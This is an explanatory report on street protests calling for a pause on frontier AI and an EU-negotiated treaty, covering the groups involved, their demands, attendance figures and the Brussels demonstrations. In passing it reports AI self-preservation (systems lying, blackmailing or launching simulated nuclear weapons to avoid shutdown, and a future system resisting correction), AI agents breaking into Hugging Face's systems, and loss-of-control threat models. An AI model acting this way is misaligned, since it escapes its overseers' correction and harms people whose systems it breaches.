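# Street protest in the campaign to pause AI, and the demand that the EU negotiate a treaty

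## Who protests against frontier AI, and what do they want?

Since May 2023, campaigners in Europe, North America and elsewhere have demonstrated to stop or pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and planning a journey. Most of the campaigners do not object to narrow systems, which do a single job, such as spotting tumours in scans.

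Many protesters fear what AI companies may build next more than the products now on sale. Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at essentially all intellectual work. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, a press release from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, defines it a little more loosely, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a nearer and vaguer milestone, usually meaning a system about as capable as a person at most kinds of mental work.

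The fear of losing control starts with how developers build AI systems. Engineers train a large model rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's output scores well on a huge stock of examples. Engineers can test the result, but they cannot reliably tell from the parameters what the model will do in situations they never tried. Alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. When a chatbot is badly aligned, the company notices and corrects it, but a system that planned better than its overseers might foresee the correction and prevent it. If AI became better at AI research than the best human researchers, each generation might build the next, with less and less time to catch mistakes.

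Some of the people who voice this fear work in the industry. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, by the American campaign group Irreplaceable, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Campaigns choose quotations that suit their case, and his estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, among others who share the fear. It also reports that other opponents of AI dismiss the subject as industry hype.

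### What a pause would cover, and what would end it

A pause is a halt to training AI systems more powerful than today's until agreed safety conditions are met. The fullest version comes from PauseAI, an international protest group. Its October 2024 proposal covers any general-purpose model that has more than 10¹² parameters, uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 (PauseAI, 2024). The revised proposal replaces the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of academic subjects (PauseAI, 2025). Both versions exclude narrow systems.

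Today's frontier models are well past these lines, so the proposal, read literally, is stricter than a freeze at today's level. It would bar companies from training new models of a kind they have sold for years, unless someone could guarantee that the models were safe. It does not call for deleting existing models.

PauseAI's proposal is in practice a licensing system, which is more complicated than the word "pause" suggests. Each new training run above a certain size would be prohibited unless an international agency approved it. The agency would be similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Each release would also need its approval, which it would consider separately after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities.

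PauseAI wants the pause to last until people know how to build such systems safely and how to keep them under democratic control. It gives no date and no measurable test for either condition. It also concedes that alignment may have no solution, in which case it wants training never to resume, so a pause that it calls temporary could be permanent. As Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, a statement by scientists and public figures in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that its development will be safe and controllable. Under the treaty in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, development would continue until AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, judge the risks unacceptable, and only then would the pause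 begin.

### Why campaigners want a treaty

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* starts from the expectation that no company or country will pause alone, because a company that did would lose customers to its rivals and a country that did might cede military and economic power to other countries. The group still urges individual countries to act immediately, especially the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are based. But it does not believe such a pause would last long unless other countries joined.

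The campaign therefore demands a pause treaty, a binding agreement between states to impose and verify a pause, and protesters in Brussels have asked the European Union to negotiate one. In 2024 PauseAI wanted a summit to produce a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign. By February 2025, after three summits had produced nothing binding, it wanted a new, faster process that included both the United States and China and that no single country could veto. It still wanted every country to join, but did not explain how to combine that with speed. Elmore, writing in *Pause World* as the director of PauseAI US, would accept a treaty between only the United States and China at first, arguing that even this would ease the pressure to race and give other states something to join.

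Researchers have drafted several such agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and sets two limits on computing power. States would allow no AI development above the higher limit, the Moratorium Threshold, and would regulate AI above the lower one, the Danger Threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep the AI applications they already use.

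All of these drafts depend on inspection, because the parties would not trust one another. Large training runs need many specialised chips from a highly concentrated supply chain, so PauseAI suggests tracking the chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers. Research is harder to police than hardware. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

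### The case for a pause and the case against

The case for a pause is that the world may get only one attempt at building superintelligence safely. Nobody knows how long alignment will take to solve, and *Is pausing AI possible*, a post on an effective altruism forum, gives as its first reason that there may not be enough time before human-level systems arrive. Meanwhile, companies add capabilities as fast as they can because each expects the others to do so. If they reach superintelligence before anyone can control it, the mistake may be permanent, because the system would be better at keeping itself running than its makers would be at stopping it. An unnecessary pause would delay medicines and reduce growth, but people could lift it. On this view, a moderate probability of disaster is enough to justify a pause, even if disaster is not the likely outcome.

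Opponents reply that a pause would definitely do harm, while the danger it is meant to prevent is uncertain. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review of one plan for a slowdown, describes the loudest objection as the claim that superintelligence is not coming any time soon. Others accept the danger but argue that a pause could make it worse. Chips would keep improving while large training runs were stopped, and once the pause ended, developers could use all of that hardware at once, causing a sudden jump in capabilities. The AI researcher Nora Belrose makes this argument, known as the hardware overhang, in a passage that PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* reproduces. Safety researchers may also need more capable models to study, and if careful developers stop, those who ignore the pause can overtake them. PauseAI answers that the pause should extend to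 relevant improvements in hardware, and it would let an authority approve certain training runs so that safety research could continue. These measures address the objections, but limiting chip design would make a treaty harder to negotiate, and allowing exceptions would make it harder to police.

### Pause, ban and freeze

Protesters use "pause", "ban", "stop" and "freeze" almost interchangeably on their placards, but the demands differ in what they would prohibit and whether the prohibition could end.

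A conditional pause on training powerful models ends, at least in principle, when its conditions are met, whereas a permanent ban on superintelligence has no end condition. The protest group Stop AI argues that no experiment could ever prove that a system more intelligent than people will never want something that leads to human extinction, so nobody should ever build one. PauseAI thinks the control problem may be insoluble, while Stop AI is certain that it is and wants a federal AI agency to employ only people who agree.

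The demand for a ban has also reached the US Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also impose a separate pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. They define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Many researchers would call such a system AGI, so the bill would forbid more than its title suggests.

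"Freeze" is the loosest of the terms. It comes from the American movement of the 1980s to halt the nuclear arms race on both sides. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, recommends that movement to AI campaigners as a model. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* reported that organisers of the student walkouts of October 2026 wanted an immediate freeze on AI development until the public has a voice in it, along with safeguards against catastrophe and an economic stake in the benefits. The same report describes the aim as a freeze on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that one organiser in Colorado asked for a statewide moratorium and for guardrails on data centres.

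A limit on training would leave existing AI services and most construction alone, whereas a halt to building data centres would slow all AI, including harmless kinds. Not all opponents of data centres want a moratorium. HumansFirst, a group that planned protests in at least 125 American locations in July 2026, objects to secret deals and heavy water use. But CNA's *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* reports that the group's co-founder said she did not support moratoriums on approvals.

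Job losses are among the freeze campaign's main grievances, but its reported demands don't include a ban on automation. Stop AI comes closer to demanding one, since it would forbid AI tools for a given purpose in any profession where a majority of members voted against them.

### The main groups

PauseAI is the oldest of the five groups that appear repeatedly in accounts of the protests. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and organisations in the United States and Britain campaign under the same name. It wants the global pause and the treaty. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that PauseAI bars its members from any illegal activity.

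Stop AI, an activist group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, demands that governments permanently ban AGI and destroy every existing model at least as capable as GPT-4. It eventually wants to limit the training of any neural network to 10¹² operations, which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds; the figure probably comes from confusing an amount of computation with a speed. The group rejects violence but embraces civil disobedience, including blockades of company entrances. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens its approach to that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

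Pull the Plug began in Britain at the end of 2025. Its founders, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, are Frieda Lurken, who also helped to found Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. The group calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary residents hear evidence and decide how AI should develop. Such an assembly might decide against a pause. Pull the Plug has campaigned through marches, and the organisers advertised the one it held jointly with PauseAI in February 2026 as nonviolent.

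Stop the AI Race addresses companies instead of governments. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who earlier went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, leads its marches in San Francisco, which the group advertises as peaceful. The group's single demand is that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company "credibly does the same", as Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes from its website. A chief executive could agree to that and give up little, since the promise binds nobody until all have made it. Stop The AI Race notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause.

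The Freeze AI coalition is the newest and the broadest. Its organiser is Irreplaceable. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026 to win federal legislation. The coalition's eighteen listed partners include the Women's March, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race, and its chosen tactic is walking out of classes and work.

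These groups draw both safety campaigners, who fear catastrophe from future systems, and ethics campaigners, who object to the harm AI does now to jobs, artists' livelihoods, privacy or the environment. Understanding AI found that most people at a San Francisco march in March 2026 feared an AI takeover, although several speakers discussed chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. In London a month earlier, Transformer found picture-book illustrators, a musician and people worried about water use alongside the more familiar academics and technologists.

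### Inside and outside strategies

People who follow an inside strategy seek change through expert advice, private lobbying or jobs in government and AI companies, while those who follow an outside strategy use public pressure, such as protests, petitions and media campaigns. Before 2023 almost everyone who worked on AI safety followed an inside strategy, doing alignment research at the companies, advising officials or writing for think tanks.

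Besides habit, one reason for this was that the problem looked technical, and the few people who understood it could often get the few who were building the systems to listen. UnHerd adds that people in the field were wary of campaigning because they worried that they would not be taken seriously. Some also feared that public involvement would make AI safety a partisan issue, as had happened with climate change in the United States. And until ChatGPT brought the technology to a mass audience, there were few people to mobilise.

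Transformer credits inside work with helping to bring about President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the British government's institute for testing AI models and the safety requirements in the EU's AI Act. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU has delayed parts of the Act. Companies and investors have also put large sums into politics, including more than $100m into one network of American campaign funds that supports candidates friendly to AI.

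Campaigners who favour public pressure think that good arguments in private are not enough. PauseAI UK holds that serious action is more likely if large numbers of citizens openly ask for a pause. PauseAI, founded in May 2023, was the first sustained attempt to organise those citizens. Two months earlier, an open letter from researchers and executives had called for a six-month pause. PauseAI found it hard to recruit from the existing AI safety field. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said her group's protests were small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

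## How have the demonstrations grown since 2023?

PauseAI began demonstrating in May 2023, the month it was founded. Its list of early protests starts with four days outside Google DeepMind's London office, from 19 to 22 May. In the same week, campaigners stood outside OpenAI in San Francisco and Microsoft in Brussels. By mid-August the list had eleven entries, six of them in London and the rest as far apart as New York and Melbourne. The list doesn't give attendance figures, but the crowds were probably small, because the director of PauseAI UK has written that the group's largest protest before its 2025 organising drive had fewer than 50 people.

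### Protests timed to the summits

From autumn 2023, PauseAI planned many of its protests around a series of international AI summits. The first summit opened on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. A forum post, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, announced demonstrations for 21 October in seven places in six countries. The post appeared before the protests, so the claim in its title was a prediction. The organisers complained that politicians were mostly meeting the heads of AI companies, and that no law then being drafted would prevent or even delay superintelligence. Campaigners also protested at Bletchley Park on the summit's opening day.

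On 12 February 2024, PauseAI and a second group protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. OpenAI had recently removed a ban on military use from its terms of service, and The Decoder reported that both groups wanted the company to stop working with the military and stop pursuing AGI.

The next international protest took place on 13 May 2024, shortly before the second summit, which was held in Seoul. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) counted 14 cities, including London, Sydney and São Paulo, while Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*, counted 13 countries. PauseAI could therefore find volunteers in many countries, but seldom in more than one city per country. The protesters wanted the ministers going to Seoul to stop companies from training models more powerful than GPT-4. In KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils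 Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause*, Meindertsma called for an international treaty and said that only the 22 people in the room in Seoul had the power to stop the race. KQED also reported that the summit would have far fewer participants than Bletchley Park, and that Brazil's government was among those staying away.

Before the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, about 20 PauseAI members met in London's Parliament Square to demand a temporary halt, Jones reported in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*.

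At its protest at Google DeepMind in London on 30 June 2025, PauseAI made a narrower demand, though a moratorium remained its eventual goal. Google had promised at the Seoul summit to test its models rigorously. PauseAI (2025) accused it of breaking that promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a testing report and publishing only a thin one a month later. The protesters asked Google to set a timetable for future reports and to name the government agencies and independent testers that examined each model. They also asked it to count any publicly available model as deployed, so that it could not postpone a report by calling a release experimental. Loubser reports in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that they held a mock trial outside the company's office.

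PauseAI called this its biggest protest yet, but the timing increased the turnout. The group had just held a two-day training conference in London for volunteers from around the world, and PauseAI UK had told them in advance, in *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), that it would use their presence to hold its largest protest. Loubser met one man who had flown in from Philadelphia. The turnout is therefore a poor guide to how many Londoners would have come on an ordinary Monday.

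### The marches of 2026

The London march of 28 February 2026 was several times larger. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led it past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, briefly stopping traffic on a main road. PauseAI (2026) demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. It also complained that the British government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had not even held a consultation on a new law. Afterwards the marchers discussed their fears in small groups, in an "assembly" modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wants.

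Three weeks later, on 21 March, Stop the AI Race held the first of its four San Francisco demonstrations of the year. Protesters marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with the group's demand for a conditional pause. Stop The AI Race (2026) pointed out to participants that Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause a month earlier.

More organisations backed the second march, on 11 July. *San Francisco*, from the left-wing German news site rf-news, names six, including PauseAI, Stop AI and QuitGPT. It says earlier protests outside OpenAI had led to arrests, but this time the police closed streets for the marchers. The Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, describes the aim as an international agreement to stop training larger models, in China as well as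 the United States. Under the agreement, researchers who now work on those models would move to narrow applications and safety.

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report from about early October reposted by Formosa Deportiva, says that PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week.

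The surge did not produce a large crowd in San Francisco. Stop the AI Race marched there on 17 September during Dreamforce, a business software conference with around 43,000 visitors. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) counted only dozens of protesters, though an organiser quoted in KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) had hoped for "many people". But the march began at nine on a Thursday morning, when most people with jobs could not come, and those who sign up with PauseAI may live anywhere in the world. The marchers finished at City Hall, where they asked the city to declare a local AI state of emergency. They also urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to resign.

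The American walkout of 20 October reached far more places. KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, and UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, relaying France 24, counted more than 50 cities. Only about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco. In Boston, organisers had told Boston 25 News that they expected students from MIT, Harvard and five other institutions (*Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, 2026). The station's report on the day, *From classrooms to State House* (2026), says that "some students" walked out at colleges such as Northeastern, but gives no number.

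On 14 November Stop the AI Race shifted its protests from companies to governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were to meet the following week at a summit in Shenzhen, and the protesters wanted them to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reported about 150 people in San Francisco and simultaneous rallies in about twenty cities, including Montreal and Berlin. Pause IA, the French group, said about a hundred people joined its march in Paris. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, joined a demonstration in Washington. A video in Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026) shows a demonstration in New York.

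San Francisco had one march that day, although the reports could suggest two. The crowd gathered outside OpenAI and then set off. Enikos, a Greek news site, describes the gathering, while La Nación describes people marching behind a band. Both rely on Agence France-Presse and include the figure of 150, the speech by Trazzi and an interview with Zack Davis, a former software engineer carrying an AI-generated placard.

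Five days later Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026), about 30 people protested outside the Nasdaq in New York and roughly three times as many at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Police arrested several of the New York protesters. On the weekend of 21 and 22 November PauseAI UK marched in London again. Yeni Şafak reported that hundreds of protesters called for a pause in advanced AI and tighter regulation.

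The table covers the main events outside Brussels.

| Date | Place | Target | Demand | Attendance | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | London | Google DeepMind | Pause | No figure | PauseAI lists the event only |
| 21 Oct 2023 | Seven places in six countries | Governments, before the Bletchley Park summit | Rules to prevent superintelligence | No figure | *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* gives places only |
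| 1 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | Pause | No figure | PauseAI lists the event only |
| 12 Feb 2024 | San Francisco | OpenAI | End military work and stop developing AGI | No figure | The Decoder describes the demands |
| 13 May 2024 | 14 cities in 13 countries | Ministers, before the Seoul summit | Pause above GPT-4, treaty | No figure | DailyAI (cities), Gordon (countries) |
| 9 Feb 2025 | London | Governments, before the Paris summit | Temporary halt | About 20 | Jones |
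| 30 June 2025 | London | Google DeepMind | Publish safety tests | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 Feb 2026 | London | OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind | Chief executives to back a pause | About 300 at peak; more than 300; 500 over the day | Transformer; PauseAI; Pull the Plug |
| 21 Mar 2026 | San Francisco | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Conditional pause | Dozens at the start; nearly 200 | Campbell; the organiser |
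| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Conditional pause, international agreement | Over 200; about 350; about 400 | Hindustan Times; rf-news; Financial Express |
| 17 Sept 2026 | San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | Pause, treaty, local emergency | Dozens | Africanews |
| 20 Oct 2026 | About 50 US cities and campuses | Congress, AI companies | Freeze | About two dozen in San Francisco; no national total | KQED |
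| 14 Nov 2026 | San Francisco | Trump and Xi | Treaty banning superintelligence | About 150 | Agence France-Presse, in La Nación |
| 14 Nov 2026 | Paris | Governments | Treaty | About 100 | Pause IA, in La Nación |
| 19 Nov 2026 | New York | Anthropic's stock market listing | Freeze, among other causes | About 30 | Elbadil |
| 19 Nov 2026 | San Francisco | Anthropic | Global ban on self-improving AI, national regulation | About 90 | Elbadil |
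| 21–22 Nov 2026 | London | AI companies and governments | Pause, tighter regulation | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

### Why the counts differ

Estimates for the London march of 28 February range from a couple of hundred to 500, partly because people were counting different things. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers everyone who took part during the day, including people at the assembly. Both figures could be right, because people come and go and a day's total is normally higher than the peak. An observer who counted early, or saw only part of the march, could have counted a couple of hundred. The peak is the better figure to compare with other marches, since few organisers publish a total for the day.

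Attendance figures for the first San Francisco march also differ. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of people outside Anthropic, where the march began. Trazzi claimed nearly 200 and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. More people may have joined along the route, but his figure is also close to the 189 people whom the online event page lists as having gone, and such lists tend to overstate attendance. The event page for the DeepMind protest of June 2025 lists 129 people (PauseAI, 2025), whereas Transformer put the crowd at a few dozen. The page for that weekend's training conference listed 96 people, but PauseAI UK said around 60 attended. At the conference's rate, 189 registrations would mean about 120 marchers, although Stop the AI Race also took anonymous registrations on a second site.

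The three figures for 11 July can't be reconciled in this way, because none of the reports explains how anyone counted the crowd. The San Francisco march had barely grown since March if a little over 200 people took part, but had doubled if 400 did.

Some figures that look independent come from a single source. Every newspaper that printed 150 for 14 November may have taken the figure from the same agency reporter. Yeni Şafak's article on the November march in London uses almost the same words as PauseAI's press release to report that more than 300 people marched in February, so it presents an organiser's estimate as background fact.

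### What has grown

Growth is clearest in London. About 20 people came in February 2025, a few dozen that June and around 300 in February 2026. Even the lowest estimate for February 2026 is about ten times the turnout a year earlier. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said in February that every protest the group held was bigger than the last. The November march may have been larger still, but the reported turnout of "hundreds" could mean fewer people than in February or many more.

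Attendance at Stop the AI Race's San Francisco marches peaked in July. The next two marches were smaller, even though the news about AI had become much more alarming. The September march was on a weekday morning, which could explain its lower turnout, but the one on 14 November drew only about 150 people even though it was on a Saturday and coincided with a meeting of two presidents. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student who was there, told Agence France-Presse that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but that stopping would leave silence.

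The campaign has also spread to more places. International protests went from seven locations in October 2023 to 14 cities in May 2024 and about twenty in November 2026. The last figure is the least certain, because Enikos reports only that the organisers had announced rallies in about twenty cities, and most of those rallies have no published turnout. The October walkout took place in more locations, but fifty rallies the size of San Francisco's would have drawn only about 1,200 people nationwide.

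Attendance figures do not measure how many people support a pause. Almost none exist for the first two years, and organisers have more reason to publicise a record than a low turnout. The counts also do not distinguish newcomers from the same few dozen activists returning. The jump in London between June 2025 and February 2026 coincided with the arrival of Pull the Plug and other partners, so some of the growth came from existing groups joining together. As Transformer noted, 300 people is tiny by the standards of London's large protests.

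### A wider crowd

Most of the early protesters worried about superintelligence. Separately, workers were already protesting about AI. Around the Paris summit of February 2025, translators, screenwriters, dubbing actors and journalists demonstrated in the city about their jobs, Trend's *Umelá inteligencia ohrozuje ich živobytie. V Paríži protestovali kreatívci aj novinári* reported. They objected that employers were imposing AI without the consent of people who knew the work, and they wanted a debate on how to limit the damage. They did not ask for a pause in training frontier models.

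A year later some of these groups marched together in London. Global Action Plan, an environmental charity, supported the February march and coordinated several demonstrations against data centres across Britain that weekend. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, gave a speech at the march about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. The organisers also reached people who do not usually read about AI policy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models dominated the technology news that week, but the marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following it.

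Work was the new concern in San Francisco, where technology companies had begun mass layoffs by July and many marchers feared for local jobs, according to rf-news. Financial Express reported that they also complained about rising rents and environmental harm. People from the AI industry marched with them, including a fellow of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. In October the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association joined the Boston rally with the slogan "Schools, not screens", which is about software in classrooms. A sign outside OpenAI that day read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

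Fear of extinction still draws people to the protests, though the crowd has broadened. All three marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's report on the November march in London gave it as their reason for coming. One said cyber security mattered too, but that the most dangerous systems posed an additional risk. Three people are too few to represent a crowd of hundreds. PauseAI UK was the only organiser the report named, which may explain why the three sounded more like the protesters of 2023.

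### Does a broad coalition strengthen the demand?

Supporters of a broad coalition argue that people can agree on slowing down without agreeing on why. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the London marchers in February that they had different concerns but had "all arrived at the same conclusion". Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug said that campaigners did not have to choose between present harms and less likely but very serious future ones. A broad coalition is also practical, because few people will march about a danger they have never seen, whereas many already know someone who has lost work to AI or live near a planned data centre.

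Before the July march, *You should come to the AI protest* also addressed effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of them worried that being seen at such an event would harm their standing. The post replied that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would say in public what they believed in private. It added that safety-minded people could help steer the coalition only if they turned up.

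Others think a broad coalition puts off the people it most needs. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote that he came because he admired the group's single demand, and would not have joined a march about the "diffuse" idea that AI is bad. A reader commenting on behalf of PauseAI under Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* objected to the label "anti-AI" for similar reasons. The reader said that the group opposes AGI and that many of its members are technology enthusiasts who had looked forward to what AI could do. A musician at the London march, by contrast, wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI, which would restrict many tools that PauseAI would not.

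The attendance figures do not show whether a broad coalition or a narrow demand draws more people. The July march had both and was probably the largest of the San Francisco marches. The October walkout in the same city had the broadest coalition of all but drew about two dozen people, while the 14 November march, which made the narrow demand for a treaty, drew about 150. The walkout was on a Tuesday and the treaty march on a Saturday, which might explain the whole difference.

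A coalition like July's seems the safest choice for people who want a pause, because marchers can bring their own reasons while the organisers make one request of the companies. Protesters at Anthropic's stock market listing made several demands instead. In San Francisco they split into two groups, and a speaker from one asked for a global ban on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems develop their own successors. In New York the banners called for an end to wars and to the federal immigration enforcement agency, as well as a freeze on AI. A politician could agree with much of that, or give the Boston teachers fewer screens and the data-centre campaigners stricter water rules, without limiting the training of any frontier model.

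## What happened at the Brussels demonstrations?

The two main Brussels demonstrations for a pause took place almost three years apart. In May 2023 a handful of people stood outside a Microsoft office and called for a summit. In February 2026 about 100 people gathered outside the European Parliament and called for a treaty. The protest followed a conference inside the building that morning with some members of the Parliament (MEPs).

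### Outside Microsoft, May 2023

PauseAI was a few weeks old when it called a lunchtime protest for Tuesday 23 May at the Microsoft Innovation Center on Rue Montoyer, a few streets from the Parliament. PauseAI's *About Us* describes the building as Microsoft's lobbying office and the protest as the group's first public action, although PauseAI's list of protests includes ones in London and San Francisco a few days earlier. The group was so new that people may not have agreed on which protests were its own.

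Very few people came. Politico's article on the protest was titled *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, and its web address contains what looks like an earlier headline giving the number of protesters as five. Da Rui and Fournes, who both help run PauseAI, also recall only a handful of people at the group's first protest. Their post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, is a fundraising appeal for the group.

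PauseAI (2023) chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems. But its main demand was that governments, and the EU in particular, hold a summit on the dangers of AI and pause development until the world was prepared. The group wanted an international meeting because it already believed that no company or country would pause alone.

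In its press release, PauseAI asked readers whether they would board an aircraft if half the engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. It claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% risk that superhuman AI would end humanity. It also warned that although GPT-4 could not yet hack effectively, AI might be only a few innovations away from doing so. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three years later, which supports the warning.

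PauseAI lists a June 2023 Euronews report as coverage of the protest, but the report does not mention it. The report also describes the group, which began in Utrecht, as based in Brussels. In it, Meindertsma repeated his request for a summit and an international moratorium. Euronews included the opposing view that AI was not yet advanced enough to threaten humanity and that biased or false answers were the bigger problem for now. It reported no reply from the EU and no meeting between the group and officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The summit PauseAI wanted took place that November, but Britain hosted it.

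### From training to protest

The February 2026 demonstration was the last event of PauseCon Brussels, a three-day gathering of PauseAI volunteers. The group had held a similar conference in London in June 2025. According to PauseAI UK, which organised the Brussels conference for the international group, a volunteer named Didier Coeurnelle attended the London one and liked it so much that he initiated and funded the next in Brussels.

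As in London, the organisers planned a protest after the training. PauseAI's original invitation, *PauseCon Brussels 2025*, offered lessons in community building, social media and digital organising. It also promised the group's "biggest ever protest", which organisers hoped would attract European politicians' attention.

PauseAI first planned the event for December 2025, but those dates were too close to Christmas for several of the speakers and participants, according to its November newsletter, *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. Moving the event to 21–23 February allowed the group to secure Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a standard textbook on AI. He agreed to give a talk and join a panel with European lawmakers. PauseAI offered to reimburse volunteers who could not get refunds on their December travel.

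Da Rui and Fournes report that around eighty people from fifteen countries attended. The weekend included workshops on campaign strategy and communications, and one where volunteers made placards for Monday's protest.

### Inside the Parliament

On Monday morning the campaigners and Ondřej Kolář, a Czech MEP, hosted a public conference in the Parliament building. Eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended, along with aides and journalists. Da Rui and Fournes point out that the panellists came from four political families, so interest in the subject was not confined to one side of politics. But such a conference has no formal role in lawmaking, and speaking at one does not commit an MEP to anything.

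Russell told the MEPs that the world was on course to lose control of AI and that history might record this as the "biggest moral failure of government". PauseAI's press release about the day, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, quotes him as saying that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. One bullet in six chambers gives a risk of about 17%, which is within that range.

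PauseAI names no survey for the estimate, and in 2023 it made the weaker claim that half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. It also contrasts Russell's range with the chance of a nuclear plant meltdown, which it gives as one in ten million without saying over what period. Engineers can calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of known components, but nobody can do this for superintelligence.

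Russell said that AI systems had already shown they were willing to lie, blackmail and even launch nuclear weapons to preserve themselves. He was presumably referring to simulated tests, since no AI system has launched a real one.

Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, asked the MEPs to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. He told them that most researchers at the leading companies expected AGI within two to five years. He called the EU's AI Act important but said it was not designed for the danger of a race to superintelligence. He also argued that the EU had leverage over the race because European companies make equipment needed to produce advanced chips.

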